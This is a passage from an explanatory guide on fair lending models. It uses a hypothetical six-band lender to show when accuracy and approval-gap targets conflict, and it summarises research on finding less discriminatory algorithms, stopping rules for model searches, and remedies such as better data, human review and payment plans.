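In the first row, 75.2% is the limit for every rule that uses the lender's scores and groups, including rules with separate cut-offs and lotteries. Training more models on the same information can't help. The developer should tell the committee that the best accuracy with no gap is 0.8 points short of the 76% target, and that the smallest possible gap at 76% accuracy is 5 points. The committee can then decide which target to relax.

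In the second row, the fifty models fall short of the limit, but the limit is above the target, so a model that meets the demand may exist. A firm may have searched only within one family of models, which Samad and colleagues call a "vertical" search, and not across families, which they call a "horizontal" search.

A developer can identify forbidden options by computing the limit twice, with and without the legal restriction. If the target is reachable only without it, the restriction is the obstacle. In the last row, the interval contains the 1-point tolerance. If the true loss is 0.8 points, the lender would need about 78,000 test records for an 80% chance of showing that the loss is below 1 point.

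The first finding is the hardest to establish, because the limit depends on the scores. If the scores leave out useful information, the calculated limit is too low, and a developer may call a target impossible when a better model could reach it. To show that a target is impossible, the developer therefore needs a limit that errs on the high side.

### One cut-off for both groups

If the lender keeps its score and must use the same cut-off for everyone, it has only a few options besides refusing all applicants.

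| Lowest score approved | Approval rates, A/B | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40/20 | 20 points | 68.8% |
| 0.7 | 60/35 | 25 points | 76.0% |
| 0.6 (baseline) | 70/45 | 25 points | 78.0% |
| 0.4 | 80/55 | 25 points | 76.0% |
| 0.3 | 90/70 | 20 points | 71.2% |
| 0.1 (everyone) | 100/100 | 0 points | 56.8% |

Only three of these rules are undominated. The first has a gap of 25 points at 78.0% accuracy, the second has a gap of 20 points at 71.2%, and the third has no gap at 56.8%. The 0.9 band contains 40% of group A and 20% of group B, so approving it creates a 20-point gap. The lender can offset that gap only by also approving the 0.1 band, which contains 10% of A and 30% of B. Moving from the first undominated rule to the second loses 1.36 points of accuracy per point of gap closed, compared with 0.08 for the first step with separate cut-offs.

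A lottery does slightly better. If the lender applied its current cut-off to a random 80% of applicants and approved the other 20% regardless of score, the expected gap would be 20 points and the expected accuracy 73.8%. Gillis and colleagues reject lotteries as workable alternatives because a refused applicant could keep applying until selected at random for approval.

These figures describe only the lender's present score. Dropping an input or retraining the model would produce a different table, possibly a better one. The lender could therefore say that any single cut-off on this score leaves a gap of at least 20 points unless it gives everyone the same answer, but it could not say that no lawful alternative exists.

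### Inputs that work better for one group

Sometimes no acceptable trade exists because the inputs predict well for one group and badly for the other. Liang and colleagues note that healthcare costs predict medical need better for White patients than for Black patients, and that SAT scores predict college grades better for high-income students than for low-income ones.

They study this problem but measure disparity as the difference between the two groups' error rates. They call inputs "group-balanced" if the best rule for each group gives that group a lower error rate than the other group. Otherwise the inputs are "group-skewed", and one group has the higher error rate even under the rule that suits it best.

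Suppose a lender knows only whether each applicant's credit history is good or poor. In group A, 90% of people with a good history repay and 10% of people with a poor one do. In group B, the figures are 60% and 40%. The most accurate rule for both groups is to approve people with a good history, which gives error rates of 10% in A and 40% in B. If the lender can't use group membership, it can narrow the gap between these rates only by reversing some decisions at random.

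| Decisions reversed | Errors in A | Errors in B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| A quarter | 30% | 45% | 15 points |
| Half | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

On part of some frontiers, reducing the difference between two groups' errors makes decisions worse for both groups. Liang and colleagues prove that this can happen only when the inputs are group-skewed. When the inputs are group-balanced, a proposal that raises both groups' errors can't be justified on fairness grounds, because a better rule is available.

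The lender could use group membership to confine the extra mistakes to group A, but that wouldn't help anyone in group B. Only information that better predicts repayment in group B would help them.

The six-band lender doesn't have this problem, because a cut-off of one half is best for both groups and gives each an error rate of 22%. Someone who judged fairness by error rates would see no trade-off, even though the approval rates differ by 25 percentage points. Liang and colleagues found a similar case in one of two healthcare datasets they examined, while the other was group-skewed.

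Banning a biased input, a common response to skewed information, can make matters worse. Liang and colleagues consider a regulator who controls the inputs and a firm that then picks the most accurate rule. If the firm may use group membership, banning any other input that could affect decisions leaves every regulator worse off, however much weight they give to fairness. Blurring the input, for example by reporting it in broad bands, would be better. If the firm may not use group membership, some regulators would do best to ban an input such as test scores.

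### Fairness requirements that conflict

A set of demands can also be impossible to meet because it includes too many fairness metrics. Wilms and Heitz note that most fairness criteria can't hold at the same time. For the six-band lender, each additional requirement lowers the best possible accuracy.

| Requirement | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equal approval rates | 75.2% |
| Equal approval rates and equal true positive rates | 72.6% |
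| Equal approval rates, true positive rates and false positive rates | 56.8% |

If the lender only had to equalize true positive rates, it could reach 76.7%. To meet both requirements in the second row, it approves 70% of each group. If it chose B's applicants by score, 172 of the 280 it approved would repay. That is 93% of B's repayers, compared with 87.5% of A's. To lower B's true positive rate to 87.5%, the lender would have to refuse about 14 of B's safest applicants and approve 14 of its riskiest. No committee would knowingly adopt such a rule. Under the third row, the lender has no better option than approving everyone.

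A developer can recognise this kind of conflict by dropping one requirement at a time and checking whether the rest can be met together. If the lender wants at least 75% accuracy, it can have equal approval rates or equal true positive rates, but not both. The committee then has to decide which harm matters more, even if the developer builds a better model from the same information.

### Limits of the data and failings of the model

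Wang and colleagues name the two reasons a model may perform poorly under a fairness requirement. "Aleatoric discrimination" comes from the data and limits every possible model. "Epistemic discrimination" comes from the developer's choices or lack of knowledge, and they measure it as the distance between a model and that limit. In the table of demands, the six-band lender's best trained model was 74.5% accurate at a gap of 5 points, where the limit was 76.0%. Better modelling could recover at most 1.5 points, which wouldn't be enough to bring accuracy back to 78.0% at that gap.

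Wang and colleagues find the limit by searching through tables of approval and rejection rates for repayers and defaulters in each group, rather than through models. With two groups and a yes-or-no decision, each table has only eight entries, so a computer can quickly find the most accurate one that meets the fairness requirement.

But most such tables are impossible to achieve. If the features contained no information about repayment or group, for example, a model would have to approve repayers and defaulters at the same rate. Wang and colleagues use a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell to work out which tables the features allow. Their procedure finds the best table, adds the condition that table violates most, and solves the problem again. Each round brings the estimated accuracy limit down towards the true one. When they left these conditions out, the estimated limit was close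 to 100% at every level of fairness.

The estimate stays above the true limit only if the developer accurately estimates each applicant's chance of belonging to each combination of group and outcome. Developers usually train a model to do this, so a poor model can produce a false limit. Developers can run the calculation with and without group membership as an input to check whether a legal restriction on using it is the obstacle.

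On the Adult and COMPAS data, two existing fairness methods came very close to the estimated limit. One was the reductions method, which retrains a model on reweighted records. Wang and colleagues conclude that new methods could gain little on these datasets. However, they trained and tested the models on the same full dataset to remove sampling error. A lender with a few thousand records would probably fall further short of the limit.

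Wang and colleagues then erased each feature with a probability of 10% for men in Adult and white defendants in COMPAS. For women and black defendants, they raised the probability from 10% to 50% and then 70%. They filled each blank with the feature's most common value. As more of one group's data went missing, both the estimated limit and the accuracy of the reductions method fell. When data is missing like this, they advise collecting it instead of trying a more complex model. If the chosen type of model can't represent one group's pattern, they advise trying a more complex model, since more records won't fix the problem.

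### Proving that no simple model is better

For simple models, a developer can sometimes prove that no fairer one exists. Gillis and colleagues do this for linear models, which add up weighted features and approve anyone whose total is high enough. They look for the weights that minimise the gap between groups, provided the new model doesn't refuse a larger share of repayers or approve a larger share of defaulters than the baseline does. This is stricter than requiring equal accuracy, because a model can keep its accuracy while making more of one kind of mistake and fewer of the other.

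The computer uses a yes-or-no variable to record whether the model makes a mistake on each applicant. It divides the possible weights into smaller and smaller regions, and discards a region once it can show that no model inside beats the best one found so far. When it stops, it returns the best model and a lower bound on the gap. If the model's gap equals the bound, no linear model does better on those records, but if the bound is lower, a better one may still exist. Most fairness methods can't give this proof because they use smooth substitutes for the gap.

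Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits on three public datasets, with logistic regressions and random forests as baselines. They also simulated a lender that tightened its standards and one that moved into a market with fewer repayers. In 14 of the 18 audits, they proved within an hour that the model they found was the best linear model. In one of the other four, they cut the gap between two groups' refusal rates among repayers from 13.9% to 3.3%, but couldn't show whether a smaller gap was possible. The groups were people with and without much credit history, which isn't a protected characteristic. The improvements held up on separate test records in 15 of the 18 audits.

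They also conclude that no fairer linear model could replace the random forest on the German Credit data, but the evidence is very thin. In the standard audit, the best linear model approved 49.2% of defaulters and the forest approved 47.5%, which implies a difference of one person among 59. Under a hard limit on each kind of mistake, that one person was enough to rule out the linear model, even though it refused none of the repayers and the forest refused 17.7%. A lender would gladly accept that exchange if it were real, but with 56 features and about 200 auditing records, some of the improvement probably comes from fitting the sample.

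Even a sound proof covers only linear models, the features in the dataset and the people in the sample. Gillis and colleagues call it a "localized refutation" and suggest that lenders extend it by searching other kinds of model and richer sets of features.

### Why different repayment rates are a weak defence

A firm may argue that a gap is unavoidable because the groups repay at different rates. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, calculate when that argument holds. They imagine a decision-maker who knows everyone's outcome. With that knowledge, the six-band lender would approve 64% of A and 46% of B, a gap of 18 points. It could close the gap by refusing 108 people in A who would repay, or by approving 72 people in B who would default. The second option makes fewer mistakes and leaves accuracy at 92.8%.

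In general, when accuracy is the performance measure and the groups' repayment rates differ, the highest accuracy with no gap is

1 − (smaller group's share of applicants) × (difference in repayment rates).

The proof in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* also covers measures that weigh the two kinds of mistake differently. For any model that performs at or below the threshold, there is a rule with no gap that performs at least as well. Few lending models come near 92.8% accuracy, so Laufer and colleagues call the limit "vacuous" except at extremely high accuracy. A typical lender therefore can't justify its gap by different repayment rates alone.

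The calculation doesn't help the other side much either. Many of the rules it counts would require the lender to know who will repay, and Laufer and colleagues warn that such rules aren't always available or easy to find. The six-band lender's accuracy is 78.0%, far below the threshold, but its scores allow at most 75.2% accuracy with no gap. Black and colleagues expect a less discriminatory alternative to exist in nearly all cases, but to show that one exists for a particular lender, someone has to find a model that works with that lender's features.

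Firms might also object that the search would take too much computing. Laufer and colleagues prove that determining whether any fairer rule exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. But they also give a fast method for getting as close as desired to the least discriminatory rule, which mostly answers the objection if the law requires only noticeably fairer alternatives. Their method assumes full knowledge of the population, so it doesn't show that a lender could learn such a rule from a sample.

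### Alternatives that fail on new applicants

A plaintiff can almost always produce a model that looks better than the firm's on existing records. Laufer and colleagues describe a deliberately absurd example, which approves exactly the people in the firm's old records who repaid and every applicant from the period after the firm launched its model. It is perfectly accurate on the old records and shows no gap between groups on the later ones, but no lender could use it for future customers.

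No formula cleanly separates this rule from an ordinary model that has fitted its data too closely. Developers usually check for overfitting on held-out records, but both sides may have seen all the data by the time a case reaches court. Laufer and colleagues therefore propose that a court ask whether a model can reasonably be expected to perform well in future. A simple alternative deserves more trust than a very complex one with the same results.

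They also tested whether fairness gains hold on other records. They retrained models on random samples of the Adult and German Credit data, or with different random seeds. From each set of 100 models, they chose the one with the smallest selection-rate gap on one set of records and measured its gap on another. They repeated this 2,000 times for each type of search.

| Data and model | Average change in gap | Share of searches that chose the fairest model |
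|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision tree | −4.5 points | 73% |
| Adult, logistic regression | −1.7 points | 64% |
| Adult, random forest | −1.0 points | 37% |
| German Credit, random forest | −0.6 points (not significant) | 1% |

On Adult, the random forest's performance improved along with its fairness, so the firm would have given up nothing, but logistic regression's performance fell. On German Credit, which has only 1,000 records and had a small starting gap, none of the searches reduced the gap significantly. Choosing the fairest of 100 models correctly 1% of the time is no better than chance.

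A firm that searches honestly will therefore often reject a model that later turns out fairer than the one it kept. Laufer and colleagues argue against penalising firms for this. They also warn that if two models looked equally good during development, a person suing can use later records to pick whichever did better, though the firm could not have known which would.

### Deciding when to stop

A firm can always train one more model, so it needs a rule for when to stop. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) provides one for searches that repeat the same randomised training procedure. The firm first sets the smallest expected reduction in the gap that would justify training another model. After each model, it calculates an upper bound on the further reduction expected from the next one, and it stops when the bound falls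 below that minimum.

With 95% confidence, the bound after *t* models (for *t* above 1) is

smallest gap so far × [1 − (1 + (*t* − 1)/0.05)^(−1/(*t* − 1))].

The term in square brackets is an upper bound on the chance that the next model will beat the best one so far. It shrinks as the search goes on, because a long search with the same procedure would probably have found any common type of fairer model. It is multiplied by the smallest gap so far because the next model could remove that gap completely. The bound remains valid even if the firm uses the results to decide when to stop.

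Hays and colleagues tested the rule on the Adult dataset, US employment records and New York mortgage applications, using logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees. For each combination of dataset and model type, they drew 45 samples of 3,000 people and trained 5,000 models on each sample. The gap often varied by about 20% between models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. After about 60 models, the expected gain from training another had fallen to hundredths of a percent, and in several combinations it was extremely small after fewer than ten.

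A lender shouldn't treat 60 models as a standard number, because at that point it couldn't have confirmed that the gains were so small. Hays and colleagues knew the true gain only because they had trained thousands of models for comparison. If the smallest gap so far is 15 points, the formula gives a bound of 1.7 points after 60 models, 0.15 after 1,000 and 0.01 after 20,000. A firm that expects better models to become steadily rarer can halve these figures, but it would have to defend that assumption.

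Training 20,000 models would cost about $0.80 at the experiments' rate of about $0.00004 per model. A bank with millions of records and hundreds of features would pay far more, and Hays and colleagues say their results may not represent industry practice. They expect larger samples to produce less variation between models, and so less benefit from retraining.

The rule assumes that the firm fixes the training procedure in advance and that each model is an independent draw from it, so it doesn't cover an evolutionary search, where earlier results guide later attempts. It also assumes that the amount by which luck in the test sample exaggerates the best model's fairness doesn't shrink as the search continues. The bound is for one more model. Each later model can be expected to add no more than the next one, so the expected gain from a thousand more models is at most a thousand times the bound.

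The certificate covers only the procedure the firm chose to repeat. A lender that retrains the same model 20,000 times with different random seeds does not learn whether adding rent-payment data or predicting a different target would help. Hays and colleagues suggest that a firm move on to other parts of its system once retraining stops helping. They add that a regulator could fault a firm for training a million models when a hundred would have achieved nearly the same result.

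### Better information

When the limit comes from the data, new information about the badly served group can make it possible to meet a demand that was previously out of reach. Suppose rent records divided the 40 people in group B's 0.4 band into 20 with a 70% chance of repaying and 20 with a 10% chance. Suppose too that the records added nothing for anyone else, perhaps because other applicants had long credit histories. With separate cut-offs, the lender could then approve 60% of each group with 76.0% accuracy, exactly meeting the committee's first demand, even though the records improved predictions for only 4% of applicants.

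The lender may also be able to correct an existing feature. Gillis and colleagues give the example of gross income, which can put older applicants at a disadvantage because some of their income is untaxed. Counting untaxed income at a higher value makes the measure fairer without new data. Before paying for new data, a lender should test it on a sample of people from the badly served group, since data that mainly helps the other group can widen the gap.

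### A different target

Changing the predicted outcome is one of the best-supported options. In the hospital study by Auerbach and colleagues, the improvement was significant when they measured accuracy by patients' illnesses, but not when they measured it by healthcare costs. A reviewer who accepted cost as the target might have concluded that no alternative existed.

### Human review and more of the resource

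None of the studies above tested whether human review, a larger budget or help for refused applicants would work better than another model. A firm that chooses one of these remedies can first calculate how well the remedy would have to work, and should then test it in a trial.

Suppose loan officers review everyone in the six-band lender's 0.4 band and approve 75% of those who would repay and 25% of those who would default. Accuracy rises from 78.0% to 79.5%, and the true-positive-rate gap falls from 12.5 points to 10.7. But the selection-rate gap stays at 25 points, because the band contains 10% of each group and the officers approve the same share of both. Review helps because the officers can tell repayers from defaulters within the band, perhaps by asking about an unusual missed payment. If they couldn't, their approvals would lower accuracy. The lender can check whether they can by recording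 their decisions and comparing them with later repayments.

More money can widen a disparity. If the lender could afford only 200 loans and drew the recipients at random from the 0.9 bands, it would approve about 25% of A and 12.5% of B. If it could afford 320 loans, it could approve everyone in those bands, and the gap would grow from 12.5 to 20 points. To equalise the rates without taking loans from A, it would need to give 50 extra loans to B, which may be unlawful if the groups are racial. A county that offers mental health support faces the same choice about who gets any new places.

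### Help outside the model

A lender can also try to change the outcome it predicts. In B's 0.4 band, 16 of 40 people would repay. If a flexible payment plan raised that to 20, approving the band would cause no more mistakes than refusing it, and the lender could narrow its gap by 10 points. A pilot with randomly chosen borrowers would show whether the plan raises repayment that much. Laufer and colleagues note that a person suing a firm may also propose an alternative that doesn't involve a predictive model, so a firm that has examined only models may need to search further.

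### Not using the model

If no remedy works, the firm can choose not to use the model for some or all decisions. This is easiest to justify when the model predicts no better for one group than giving all its members the same answer. Without the model, though, the lender would still have to decide who gets a loan. If its loan officers previously made decisions with 74% accuracy and a 30-point gap, going back to them would be worse on both measures than keeping the model, which has 78.0% accuracy and a 25-point gap. But if they had achieved 79% accuracy and a 12-point gap, replacing them made both measures worse. A firm therefore needs to measure its old process on similar applicants before it withdraws the model.
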